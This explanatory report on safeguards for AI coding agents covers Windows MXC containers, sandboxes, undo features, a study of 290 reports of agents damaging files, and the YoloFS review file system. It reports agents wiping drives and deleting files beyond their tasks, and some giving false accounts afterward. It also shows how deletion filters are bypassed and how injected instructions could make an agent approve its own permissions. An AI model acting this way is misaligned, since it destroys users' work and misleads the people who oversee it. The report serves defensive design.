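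Tasks took 813 milliseconds on average with both signatures, only slightly longer than the 771 without any evidence. A simpler version with one signature took 826 milliseconds despite doing less work, so much of the difference is probably noise from a sample of 30 tasks each. If malicious text hijacks the security agent, its company will still sign the misleading answer.

### Drafts for attested agent identity

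Companies that want to connect their agents need common formats for this evidence. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed the available standards in April in *AI Identity* and rated only SPIFFE, together with the related WIMSE work, as ready for production. SPIFFE checks running programs and then issues them short-lived credentials. It identifies a program but doesn't define what the program may do. OAuth, the usual way to let one application act for a user, works well for a single delegation, but no standard they reviewed covers a chain of delegations.

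Several people have submitted draft proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it, so a draft does not mean that the IETF supports the idea.

- Messous, in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines a format for attesting to a model's integrity, the origin of its training data and the limits on its use. In one example from Messous (2026), a company's agent has to attest to its model's hash before it can use a protected service. This version expired in August.
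- Damodaran (2026), in *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity*, wants an agent to prove that it is running an authorized model and policy without revealing sensitive data, and to renew the proof when it uses its authority. This version expired in October.
- Sokolov (2026), in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, links signed records of an agent's actions to hardware attestation. This is closest to what VET and AEGIS would need, and the draft remains valid until March 2027.

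Industry has been more cautious. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026), a draft by employees of Defakto Security, AWS and Zscaler, adapts WIMSE and OAuth instead of inventing a new protocol. A related draft on communication between agents (IETF, 2026) requires short-lived credentials but leaves attestation evidence optional, so an agent could comply without proving anything about its model or instructions.

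Short lifetimes matter because, according to another IETF draft, an agent's model, tools and instructions can change more often than the platform underneath. Exchanging a nonce at every link of a long chain could become cumbersome. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* include a proposal for "epoch markers", which a central service sends out periodically. Evidence containing the latest marker can't be older than that marker, and all the agents in a chain can use the same one.

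Many organizations are still far from using any of this. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organizations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If five agents share a key and a service logs that one of them deleted a file, nobody can tell from the key alone which agent did it.

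## Microsoft Execution Containers: limits on agents enforced by Windows

AEGIS detects a forbidden action only after it has happened, but an operating system can block it. A program on Windows normally gets all the permissions of the person who starts it, so a coding agent can open that person's tax returns as well as the project it is working on. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) let developers run an agent's commands with fewer permissions, which the operating system enforces.

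Microsoft announced MXC at its Build conference on June 2, 2026, and published an early version of the code. The company warned in the project's README that some of the policies MXC generated were too permissive, and that nobody should yet treat them as security boundaries. It removed the warning on October 6 and made MXC generally available on Windows 11 the next day. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of notes on the project, points out that none of the isolation mechanisms changed when Microsoft removed the warning. The notes recommend relying on MXC to prevent accidents, but not yet to stop a determined attacker.

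### One policy and three file operations

The developer specifies the permitted files and network access in a policy written in JSON, a text format for structured data. According to *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026), which traces the process in the June source code, MXC reads the policy, translates it into the operating system's own restrictions, runs the command under them and returns the output. The language model plays no part in enforcement, so even if a malicious web page caused it to request a forbidden file, the request would fail.

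A policy for the agent in the dependency update might look like this, using field names from the June preview:

```
{
  "version": "0.6.0-alpha",
  "filesystem": {
    "readonlyPaths":  ["C:\\Tools\\node"],
    "readwritePaths": ["C:\\Work\\shop"]
  },
  "network": { "allowOutbound": false },
  "timeoutMs": 600000
}
```

The agent can run the programming tools in the first folder and change anything in the second. It has no outgoing network access, and MXC ends any command that takes longer than ten minutes. Suppose the developer has already downloaded the new library into the project folder, and the agent now attempts three things:

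1. It adds the new version number to `C:\Work\shop\package.json`. The container has permission to write in this folder, so Windows saves the change.
2. The library's install script tries to read `C:\Users\dev\.ssh\id_ed25519`, a private key that the developer uses to log in to servers. The developer's account can read this file, but the container can't. The script gets an "access denied" error.
3. The agent decides to tidy up `C:\Work\shop\prices.csv` and rounds every price down, so that 19.99 becomes 19. Windows saves this change too, and the old prices are gone.

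Windows treats the first and third operations the same way because the permission depends on the file's location, not on what the agent writes there. MXC on Windows now lets the developer list `prices.csv` as a denied path, which it did not support in June. This only helps if the developer thinks of the file beforehand and the agent doesn't need to read it.

Malicious code can also get out of the container through files in the writable folder. For example, the install script could add a line to one of the project's test scripts. If the developer later runs the tests in an ordinary terminal, that line runs with the developer's full permissions and can read the private key. The policy file also needs to be outside the writable folder, because otherwise the agent could loosen the limits for its next run.

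Network limits are harder to write for this job, because an agent that downloads the library itself has to reach the public registry. Ideally the policy would allow only that address. Holmwood found code for Windows Firewall rules that apply to a single container, but Microsoft's README at the time listed filtering by host as not yet supported on Windows. Even a rule that allowed only the registry would let the agent download a malicious library from it.

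### Four kinds of container

Clubic describes four kinds of container in the October release, all with the same general policy format:

| Container | What separates the agent on Windows | Suitable work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | A restricted identity for each container | Commands and generated code | Available |
| Session | A separate account and desktop | Long tasks and graphical programs | Available |
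| WSL | A Linux container inside a virtual machine | Linux development tools | Available |
| Micro-VM | A small virtual machine | The riskiest code | Experimental |

Process containers use AppContainer, an existing Windows feature. Windows gives each container its own security identifier, which starts with almost no access, and MXC adds what the policy permits. In the June code, MXC creates the process suspended, attaches restrictions on things such as the clipboard, and then lets it run. The process also gets a fresh set of environment variables, a useful precaution because a program normally inherits these from the program that started it, and developers often keep passwords and access keys in them.

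Holmwood found three ways of enforcing the file rules. The best passes the whole policy to Windows in a single call. The weakest changes the permission settings on the real files and must restore them afterwards, so MXC records each change in case it crashes partway through.

The process containers also run on Linux, using Bubblewrap, and on macOS, using Apple's Seatbelt, but the protection differs between platforms. The notes on MXC quote the developer Simon Willison's complaint that the macOS version can't filter network traffic by hostname. Microsoft's documentation suggests putting the list of hostnames on a proxy, a program that relays the traffic.

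A session container gives the agent its own Windows account, desktop and clipboard. By default, that account can't open the user's personal folders, settings or stored secrets, so the developer has to share each folder the agent needs. Sharing a folder shares everything beneath it, so sharing all of drive C would be dangerous. The June code silently dropped requests to do so, but a comment in the code described this as an emergency measure and listed ways around it, including symbolic links (files that redirect to another location). Holmwood also notes that an unreleased part of Windows set the account's other privileges.

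The Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) runs Linux software on Windows. Open Source Watch's *Windows Developers get a Built-In Linux Container Runtime* explains that each WSL container session has its own Linux virtual machine and virtual disk. Microsoft's security software can record what happens inside the containers, and administrators can restrict where developers get container images, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft gibt WSL Containers für Windows frei*.

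A program in a process container still uses the main Windows kernel, so a kernel flaw could let it escape. A micro-VM adds another barrier by running the code in its own virtual machine. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) justifies this option by citing research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. The documentation for one version gives a start-up time of about 100 milliseconds and memory use of about 100 megabytes, which would be acceptable for many agents. That start-up time depends on a saved snapshot that exists only on Windows.

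### Enforcement, learning and permissive modes

It is difficult to predict every file that a build will need. A strict policy may block a harmless cache folder and make the build fail, and a frustrated developer may then give the agent access to the whole disk. MXC has three modes to make this less likely:

| Mode | A forbidden operation | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Fails | None |
| Learning | Fails | MXC adds it to a JSON report |
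| Permissive | Goes ahead, unless another Windows protection stops it | MXC adds it to a JSON report |

Only process containers on Windows produce these reports. In the example above, learning mode would record the install script's attempt to read the private key and block it. Permissive mode would record the attempt but allow it, so it is a poor choice for testing an unfamiliar library.

In learning mode, a build stops at the first missing file it can't do without, so the developer may have to repeat the run several times to find the rest. The stable release also has an audit option that records what a trusted tool uses and writes a policy from it. This option turns off the sandbox for that run, and the README says never to use it on untrusted code. A developer still has to read the resulting policy, because a tool may open many files it doesn't need.

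### Telling the agent's actions from the user's

Suppose `prices.csv` disappears and an administrator checks the Windows security log. Windows doesn't record every file operation by default, but the administrator had turned on auditing for this folder. The relevant entries, in simplified form, might be:

```
agent in the user's account      14:02   dev        deleted   prices.csv
agent in a session container     14:02   agent-01   deleted   prices.csv
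```

Only the second entry shows whether the developer or the agent deleted the file, because Windows runs the session container under a different account from the developer's and attributes everything done in it to that account. That entry doesn't show whether the developer had asked for the deletion. An administrator can also block the agent's account without locking the developer out of the computer.

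Coding agents mostly use process containers, which run in the user's own session. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* explains that Windows can tag an agent's processes and security tokens. Microsoft plans to use Entra, its identity service, to tell agents and users apart across a company. Intune, its device management service, would let administrators set limits on containers independently of the agent's developer.

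Neither was ready on October 7. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reported that both would come later. Two days after the release, Millward's *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026) reported that Intune policies for process containers would arrive "soon".

| Control | October 7 | Early December |
|---|---|---|
| Separate local account in session containers | Available | Available |
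| Intune control of agents on company PCs | Planned | Preview |
| Entra identities for agents on a PC | Planned | Announced, but apparently not complete |

Intune's part entered preview at Microsoft's Ignite conference in November. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) describes how Intune finds agents on a company's computers and marks a computer as noncompliant if it has an unapproved one. Entra can then deny that computer access to company data. Approved agents run under Intune policies and MXC.

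Progress on Entra is harder to judge. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft was adding identity types for local agents, including unknown ones its security software discovers. Microsoft also announced Dynamic Permissions, which would shrink or expire when an agent's task changes or ends. But on its page for developers, Microsoft still describes the central feature in the future tense, writing that Entra "will help distinguish" agents' actions from people's.

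### Agents that use the containers

Windows doesn't put every agent in a container. The agent's developer has to build MXC into the product, and the protection covers only the work that the product sends to a container. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* lists the products that Microsoft named in October:

- **Already supported:** OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw, Replit, LM Studio, Unsloth AI and NVIDIA OpenShell.
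- **Planned:** Claude Code, Manus, Perplexity and Raycast.

Microsoft's developer page now also has demonstrations from Perplexity and Simular. Simular's agent uses MXC to keep its shell commands from writing outside one folder.

A product on this list may still leave some of an agent's actions unrestricted. In Copilot's command-line version, for example, users have to turn the sandbox on, and GitHub (2026) describes the protection as applying to shell commands that Copilot starts. An agent can have other tools, such as a connection to an online database, that a restriction on shell commands wouldn't necessarily limit.

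NVIDIA's OpenShell is a separate system for running long-lived agents. On Windows, it uses MXC for isolation and adds its own controls. According to Clubic, these manage credentials, tighten network access, and control access to files and the services that run language models. A developer who wants to limit one command could use MXC directly, while OpenShell seems more useful for an agent that runs all day and has several passwords. OpenShell still depends on Windows, so a flaw in the underlying container could expose the developer's files.

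Windows 365 for Agents moves the agent to a Cloud PC, a Windows virtual machine in Microsoft's data centres that a company manages through Intune. TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities* explains that the service is mainly for programs that an agent can operate only through their windows and menus. The Cloud PC has its own identity, whose permissions can be narrower than an employee's.

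Microsoft calls the Cloud PC disposable, meaning a company can discard it if an attacker takes over the agent. This protects the employee's laptop, but not a company database that the agent can reach. Microsoft made the service generally available by June and planned to add MXC to it later.

### What Windows can undo

The policy in the example prevented the theft of a key but not the loss of the prices. Windows has several features that can restore earlier data. Microsoft designed them for failed updates, accidental deletions and programs that crash while saving, and some suit an agent's work better than others.

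**Shadow copies** preserve a whole disk volume as it was at one moment. The usual version uses copy-on-write, but Windows moves the old data to a reserved area and writes the new data in its place. The developer in the example can retrieve the old `prices.csv` without changing the rest of the disk, if a shadow copy from before the mistake exists.

An ordinary Windows PC doesn't create a shadow copy each time a program starts, and Windows deletes the oldest copies when the reserved area reaches its size limit. A program with administrator rights can delete all the copies with one command, as ransomware often does. An agent in a well-configured process container doesn't have those rights, so the container helps protect the copies.

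System Restore uses **restore points** to return Windows system files, drivers, installed programs and the registry (the database of Windows settings) to an earlier state. This could undo an agent's installation of a driver. System Restore deliberately leaves personal documents alone, so it isn't a way to recover project files.

**Point-in-time restore** returns the entire PC to a recent state, including programs, settings and the user's local files. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025 Windows at the frontier of work* (2025) listed it as a preview. In the preview, Windows saved a restore point once a day by default and kept it for up to three days.

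This would bring back the prices, but if Windows saved its last restore point at 3 a.m. and the agent made its mistake at 2 p.m., the developer would also lose 11 hours of changes to everything else on the PC. Restoring the whole PC makes more sense after an agent has damaged Windows so badly that the computer barely works.

**Transactional NTFS** is the closest of the four to what an agent needs. NTFS is the standard Windows file system, and since Windows Vista a program has been able to group changes to several files into one transaction:

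1. The program creates a transaction.
2. It opens each file through a special function that links the file to the transaction.
3. It makes its changes. Other programs continue to see the old contents.
4. It commits the transaction or rolls it back.

In the dependency update, the agent could change the project's two library files in one transaction and roll both back if the tests failed, without affecting the developer's other work.

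Few programs ever used the feature. Microsoft strongly recommends that developers use other methods, and warns that future versions of Windows may not include it. Ordinary compilers and package managers don't use the special functions, so changes an agent made with them would take effect immediately. The test program would need the special functions too, because if it opened the two files in the ordinary way, it would test the old versions. A transaction also blocks other programs from writing to the files it has changed, which is inconvenient if an agent works on them for an hour. Once the program commits the transaction, it can't roll back to the old contents.

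| Feature | Could it recover `prices.csv`? | What else would change |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow copy | Yes, if one exists from before the mistake | Nothing |
| Restore point | No | System files, programs and settings |
| Point-in-time restore | Yes, within the last few days | Everything on the PC |
| Transactional NTFS | Only before the commit, and only if the tool used it | Other files in the same transaction |

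Microsoft's published descriptions of MXC don't link any of these features to an agent's session. Holmwood lists MXC's steps for a session container: it creates the agent's account, shares the folders, starts the session, runs the program, stops the session and removes the account. None of these steps backs up the shared folders before the program runs. Removing the account doesn't undo the changes to `prices.csv`, because that file belongs to the developer's project and stays on the disk.

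The maker of an agent could fill part of this gap by creating a shadow copy just before the session starts. Creating one normally requires administrator rights, so a separate trusted program would have to do it to keep those rights from the agent. As with any snapshot, restoring a folder from the shadow copy would also undo any edits the developer had made in that folder since the copy.

Containers with their own disks offer a cruder form of undo. If an agent ruins the Linux system inside a WSL container, the developer can delete the container and start another. Deleting the container doesn't reverse changes in a Windows folder shared with it, and the valuable work is usually in that folder.

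### Proving the policy to an outsider

Suppose a client sends confidential files to a software contractor on condition that the contractor's agent can't read them. The contractor could show the client a suitable MXC policy and a log in which every attempt to open the files failed. The client would have to take both on trust, because the contractor could have written the policy afterwards or edited the log.

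MXC doesn't appear to offer anything stronger. Microsoft's June account mentions Secure Boot as a root of trust for the computer's start-up, but describes no signed report of the policy a container is enforcing. Microsoft's and Clubic's descriptions of OpenShell on Windows don't include one either. Windows 365 for Agents lets a company control its own Cloud PCs, which is different from giving the company's clients evidence about those PCs.

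Intune's new preview somewhat resembles remote attestation, since Entra refuses access to company data if a computer fails a check. But the employer runs the check for its own use, to see whether its employees' PCs meet its rules, and the client in the example is not involved.

Most of the components needed for a better proof already exist. MXC could record a measurement of the policy in the TPM when a container starts, and the client could check a TPM quote against the policy the contractor promised. The quote would also have to cover the Windows kernel and the MXC software, because an altered version of either could record the right policy and enforce a different one.

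The proof would also have to identify the harness and show which tools it had isolated, because an agent product can run some tools outside MXC.

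## Coding agents: 290 reports of damaged files and the safeguards their makers ship

Coding agents usually work directly on their user's files, so one wrong command can destroy days of work. The agents' makers have added approval prompts, command filters, sandboxes and undo features, but users keep reporting lost files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files and examines the causes.

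The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. Most (205) are GitHub issues. The rest come from social media, forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated exploits, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They left out cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

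### What happened to the files

The 207 incidents and exploits break down as follows. The percentages leave out cases in which the answer is unknown.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote bad data (44%), deleted files (39%), leaked secrets (17%) |
| Where was the harm? | Outside the project in 42% of cases |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened (68%), apologized (21%), gave a false account (11%) |
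| Could the user recover? | Easily (31%), with a lot of effort (29%), not fully (40%) |

Many of the worst cases began with routine cleanup. A user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear a project's cache, and it wiped the entire D: drive. Another agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" stands for that directory on the command line.

A third case involved Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The user's documents were in Apple's iCloud, which can store a document online and leave only an empty placeholder on the computer. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents.

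### What public reports can't show

The study can't show how often agents damage files, because nobody reports the sessions that go well. It also can't rank the products, because they have different numbers of users. Claude Code appears in 97 reports, Codex in 61, Cursor in 37, Gemini in 32 and Copilot in 28. If one product had 97 reports from 10 million sessions and another had 32 from 1 million, the second would have more than three times as many reports per session.

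People are also more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a damaged settings file. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness is known. The true share is probably lower, since someone who never notices a loss can't report it.

### Causes in the model, the harness and the user's review

Zhong and colleagues identified the harness as a cause in 218 of the 290 reports, the model in 168, and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. The counts overlap because a report can have several causes.

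The most common problem with models was an action that didn't match what the user wanted, such as deleting files when asked to archive them. In 28 reports, the harness had removed the user's instructions from the model's context while shortening a long conversation. A better model wouldn't fix this by itself, because the instructions would still be missing. Malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages were a factor in only 21 reports.

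Harnesses often restricted an agent's built-in tools but not its command line. For example, a harness might stop the agent from opening a password file with its file-reading tool but still let it print the file with `cat`. This kind of loophole appears in 77 reports.

Fixed rules contributed to 130 reports because they were either too loose or so strict that users turned them off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

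In 80 reports, nobody reviewed the agent's actions, often because the user had turned on what developers call "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"), in which the agent never asks for approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the command. Many of these look like design problems rather than carelessness, because a prompt containing only `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do.

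### Why a filter on commands misses their effects

Most harnesses compare each shell command with a list of text patterns before running it. A match can allow the command, block it or send it to the user for approval. In spring 2026, Codex's default filter had 120 rules and 4,700 lines of code.

Suppose a rule blocks every command that starts with `rm`, the usual command for deleting files. Each of these lines deletes the same price list:

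```
rm prices.csv
find . -name prices.csv -delete
python3 -c "import os; os.remove('prices.csv')"
```

The rule blocks only the first. The developer could add rules for the other two, but the agent could also put the Python code in a file and run `python3 cleanup.py`. That command contains no reference to deletion or the price list, so the filter would have to read the script and determine what it would do. An agent may get past the rule without bad intentions, by trying another method after the first one fails.

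Operating system limits like MXC's avoid this problem because they don't depend on the text of the command. Filters can still catch simple accidents, such as an `rm` command aimed at the home directory. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that includes a list of dangerous patterns in one of its five layers of protection. That is a sensible use of a filter, but a filter shouldn't be the main defence.

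### Approval fatigue

Asking the user about every doubtful command works only if the user reads the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97%. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

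Anthropic also gave the commands to a classifier, a second model that reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 937 commands (89%), and 110 got past both it and the tester.

The size of the gap may be misleading, because Anthropic makes the classifier and the testers, who weren't working on their own projects, had less to lose than real developers. The decline over a session is still good evidence of fatigue. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people review more carefully when they have fewer and more meaningful decisions to make.

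Anthropic says Claude Code now uses the classifier by default in interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. The company warns that the classifier doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace human review of sensitive operations.

### Sandboxes and their exceptions

A sandbox restricts what a command can reach, so the harness doesn't have to ask about every command. The main products have different defaults:

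| Product | Sandbox by default | If the sandbox blocks a command |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | The agent can ask to retry outside it |
| Codex | On | Codex asks the user for approval |
| Cursor | On | Cursor offers to rerun the command outside it |
| Gemini CLI, Copilot in VS Code, Copilot CLI | Off | Applies only if the user turns the sandbox on |

The entries for Cursor, Gemini CLI and Copilot in VS Code come from documentation that Zhong and colleagues consulted in spring 2026, and these defaults can change quickly. In June, Cursor's command-line version gained an optional mode that runs commands in the sandbox where possible and sends most others to a classifier.

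According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex normally lets commands change files only in the project's workspace and turns off network access by default. In the dependency update, the agent needs the network to download the library, so Codex must ask the user unless they have already set a rule that allows it. If the user agrees to run the install command outside the sandbox, the library's install script runs outside it too.

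With Claude Code's sandbox on, the user can instead approve the registry's address and keep the command inside the sandbox. This is safer because the install script still can't change files elsewhere on the disk, though it may be able to read them. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that the default settings allow commands to read credential files, so users have to block access to those files separately.

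If a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can request a retry without it. Anthropic explains that the decision depends on the session's permission mode:

- In manual mode, the user decides.
- In auto mode, the classifier decides.
- In the mode that bypasses permissions, the retry runs without a prompt.

An earlier rule that allows the command can also approve the retry automatically. Users can turn retries off. By default, Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start, for example, because a required program is missing. On Windows, the sandbox works only if the user runs Claude Code inside WSL2 (Windows Subsystem for Linux 2).

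Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, yet the sandbox is off by default. One likely reason is the setup work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

A strict sandbox, like an MXC container, could have protected the D: drive and the home directory, but not the files in the agent's project folder.

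### What the undo features restore

Several harnesses save checkpoints that the user can return to, but they don't all save the same things:

| Product | Edits made with the agent's own tools | File changes made by shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Restores most of them | Usually doesn't restore them |
| Codex, as of August 2026 | Doesn't restore them | Doesn't restore them |
| Copilot CLI | Restores them in a Git project | Restores them in a Git project |

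Claude Code creates a checkpoint each time the user enters a prompt. Suppose that, during a dependency update, the agent uses its editing tool to change `package.json`, which lists the project's libraries. It then runs `npm install` in the shell, which downloads the new library and updates `package-lock.json`, the record of exact versions. If the developer rewinds to the checkpoint, Claude Code restores `package.json` but leaves `package-lock.json` and the downloaded library as they are, so the two files no longer match.

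The developer can usually fix that by running the installer again. A deleted file is more serious. If the agent removed `prices.csv` with a shell command and had never changed it with an editing tool, Claude Code has no copy to restore.

Anthropic lists other gaps. Rewinding doesn't undo most edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. Claude Code keeps file copies for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic recommends also using Git, the standard program for recording versions of a software project.

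Codex briefly had an experimental undo command, which OpenAI removed after it caused more problems than it solved, according to *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026). Codex can still return to an earlier point in a conversation, but this leaves the files unchanged (Vaughan, 2026). The agent may then find faulty code in the project with no record of having written it.

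Copilot CLI takes a snapshot of the workspace before it acts on each prompt. GitHub states that the feature uses Git to track and restore files, so it works only in a Git repository with at least one commit. The snapshots cover more changes than Claude Code's checkpoints, because Git can detect a changed file no matter which tool changed it.

### Shadow Git repositories

Git stores the contents of each file under a hash, and a "commit" records the state of the project's files at one moment. It normally keeps this history in a folder called `.git` inside the project. Some harnesses keep a second history elsewhere, known as a shadow repository:

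```
~/shop/               project files
~/shop/.git/          the developer's history
~/agent-data/shop/    the harness's snapshots
```

The harness saves snapshots of the project's files in the shadow repository as the agent works. An unchanged file has the same hash as before, so Git doesn't store it again. The harness can list everything that changed by comparing two snapshots, and it undoes the changes by copying the older versions back into the project.

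Docker Agent, from the software company Docker, can take snapshots of a project so that the user can undo the latest change or return the project to its state before the agent started. Docker says the snapshots never add commits to the developer's own history.

Codex's discontinued undo command used a related method. It saved "ghost commits" in the project's own repository without attaching them to any branch, according to the description of an OpenAI code change, *feat: git tooling for undo*. This also kept them out of the developer's visible history, but deleting the `.git` folder would delete them too. In one of the 290 reports, an agent deleted a project's `.git` folder, along with at least 76 commits that the developer had not uploaded anywhere. A shadow repository in a folder that the agent couldn't write to would have survived.

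Shadow repositories also miss some files inside the project. Developers usually tell Git to ignore password files, downloaded libraries and large output files, and Docker Agent's snapshots follow the same rules. If an agent overwrites an ignored password file, the snapshot has no earlier version to restore. Including every file would fix this, but Git would have to scan and store much more data.

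Files outside the project are a bigger gap, because 42% of the cases involved harm there. Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes for review wherever on the disk the agent makes them.

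## YoloFS: a file system that holds an agent's changes for review

YoloFS is a research file system for Linux that sits between an agent and the computer's ordinary file system. The agent's programs read and write files as usual, but their changes go into a holding area and reach the real files only when the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues put these controls in the file system because every deletion and overwrite must pass through it, no matter which command causes the change.

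YoloFS is designed to show what each of an agent's commands changed, make those changes reversible, and block access to sensitive files until the user has decided whether to allow it. Blocking is necessary because nobody can reverse a read. If a library's install script reads the developer's private key, the script has a copy in memory and can send it anywhere the network allows. Restoring every file on the disk wouldn't take that copy back, and the developer would have to replace the key on every server that accepts it. YoloFS therefore checks permission before a program opens a file, and relies on undo only for changes.

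### Staging a change

YoloFS has to stage changes cheaply, because it handles every file operation in the session. It does this by keeping the contents of files apart from their names, in three structures:

- The file store holds the contents of new and changed files in one numbered series, with no folders.
- The override tree is a map in memory from each changed path to its current contents. A path can lead to a file in the store, to an original file on the disk, or to nothing, which means that the agent deleted it.
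- The journal is a file on the disk. The kernel adds a record to it for every change to the map, and never alters earlier records.

When a program first opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into the store, and the program changes the copy. YoloFS doesn't copy anything when a file or folder is renamed, because only the map has to change.

Suppose a project contains `package.json`, `prices.csv` and `old.js`, and the agent makes four changes. In the journal, S stands for a staged file, R for a rename and D for a deletion.

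| The agent's action | Journal record | New entries in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Edits `package.json` | `S package.json 1` | `package.json` → stored file 1 |
| Renames `prices.csv` to `prices-old.csv` | `R prices.csv prices-old.csv` | `prices-old.csv` → original `prices.csv`; `prices.csv` → nothing |
| Creates a new `prices.csv` | `S prices.csv 2` | `prices.csv` → stored file 2 |
| Deletes `old.js` | `D old.js` | `old.js` → nothing |

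The agent now sees a folder with a new price list, the old one under its new name, and no `old.js`. The three original files are unchanged on the real disk. A developer who opens the folder in an editor outside YoloFS still sees them, so any test of the agent's work has to run inside YoloFS.

The developer can review a list of the differences and then commit or abort. To commit, YoloFS repeats the journal's actions on the real disk in the same order, because writing the new `prices.csv` before renaming the old one would destroy the old prices. To abort, YoloFS discards the stored files and clears the map.

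### Snapshots and travel

An agent may notice a mistake only several commands later, when some of its other changes are worth keeping. YoloFS lets it take snapshots along the way and return to any of them, which Zhong and colleagues call travel. A snapshot is just a marker in the journal, and so is a travel. The markers divide the journal into segments:

```
segment 1    S package.json 1
             snapshot "before build"
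segment 2    S package.json 2
             D src/app.js
             travel to "before build"
segment 3    S src/app.js 3
```

In segment 2, a build script changes `package.json` and deletes `src/app.js`. Stored file 1 dates from before the snapshot, so YoloFS makes a copy for the script to change and keeps the earlier version of `package.json` as file 1. The agent then sees that `src/app.js` is missing and travels back. YoloFS rebuilds the map from segment 1 alone, which restores `src/app.js` and points `package.json` to file 1 again. The agent edits the restored source file in segment 3.

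Segment 2 no longer affects what the agent sees, but its records and its copy of `package.json` are still there, so the developer can find out what the build script did even if the agent leaves it out of its account. If going back was a mistake, the agent can travel to the end of segment 2, and segment 3 becomes inactive.

The kernel keeps only the current map in memory, so ordinary file operations don't slow down as snapshots accumulate. To travel to an earlier moment, a separate command-line program reads the journal, works out the map for that moment and passes it to the kernel, which swaps it in in a single step. Travel restores files but not running programs.

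### Permission rules for paths

YoloFS attaches permissions to files and folders, and the most specific rule applies. Rules for the dependency update might be:

```
/home/dev/shop         allow
/home/dev/shop/.env    deny
/home/dev/.ssh         hidden
/usr                   read-only
everything else        ask
```

"Deny" blocks the password file `.env` but leaves its name visible, while "hidden" makes the folder of private keys appear not to exist. The default, "ask", pauses the program trying to access the file and sends the user a request with the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can allow or refuse once, or turn the answer into a rule for that file or for a folder that contains it. Zhong and colleagues call this progressive permission, because the user develops the rules during the session instead of having to get them right at the start.

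Linux's existing tools make this difficult. According to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, Landlock, a Linux feature that some agents' sandboxes use, can tighten a running program's permissions but not loosen them. It also can't block one file inside a folder the program is allowed to use. If a developer starts with strict rules and then finds that the build needs another folder, they have to restart the program with new rules.

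Rules for paths are also easier to reuse than rules for commands. In one example, Codex wrapped a simple text replacement in several lines of checks and offered not to ask again about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. Accepting would let it edit any file this way without asking. A rule for the one file being edited would still apply if the agent used a different command.

However, a rule for a path doesn't distinguish between the programs that access that path. The package manager may have a good reason to read `/home/dev/.npmrc`, which often contains a login token for the library registry. If the developer answers with a rule that allows this, a malicious install script can also read the token without a new request.

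### Decisions that stay with the user

YoloFS lets the agent take snapshots, travel between them and undo its changes, because these steps are all reversible. A commit changes the real files, so the user decides whether to commit. If the agent made that decision, it could mistake damage for normal output and make the damage permanent.

The user also answers the permission requests. If the agent could answer them, malicious instructions in a web page could get it to open a private key and approve the request itself. The agent normally runs under the user's own account, so the protection depends on preventing the agent from using the program that answers requests or the command that commits changes.

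In their tests, Zhong and colleagues used a Claude Code hook that passes shell commands to YoloFS. Such a hook doesn't cover the harness's built-in editing tools, which seem to write straight to the real disk. Starting the whole harness inside YoloFS avoids this problem.

### When another program changes the same file

Staging can also cause a developer's edits to be lost. Suppose the agent edits `package.json` at 2:00, and YoloFS copies the file into its store. At 2:30 the developer adds a line to the real `package.json` in an ordinary editor. At 3:00 the developer commits the agent's work, and YoloFS replaces the real file with the agent's version, which doesn't contain the developer's line.

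Zhong and colleagues do not describe a check for this before a commit. They give each agent an isolated view of the files and leave conflicts between sessions to other systems. A developer might spot the problem in the list of differences, but only by reading it closely enough to notice that their own line is missing.

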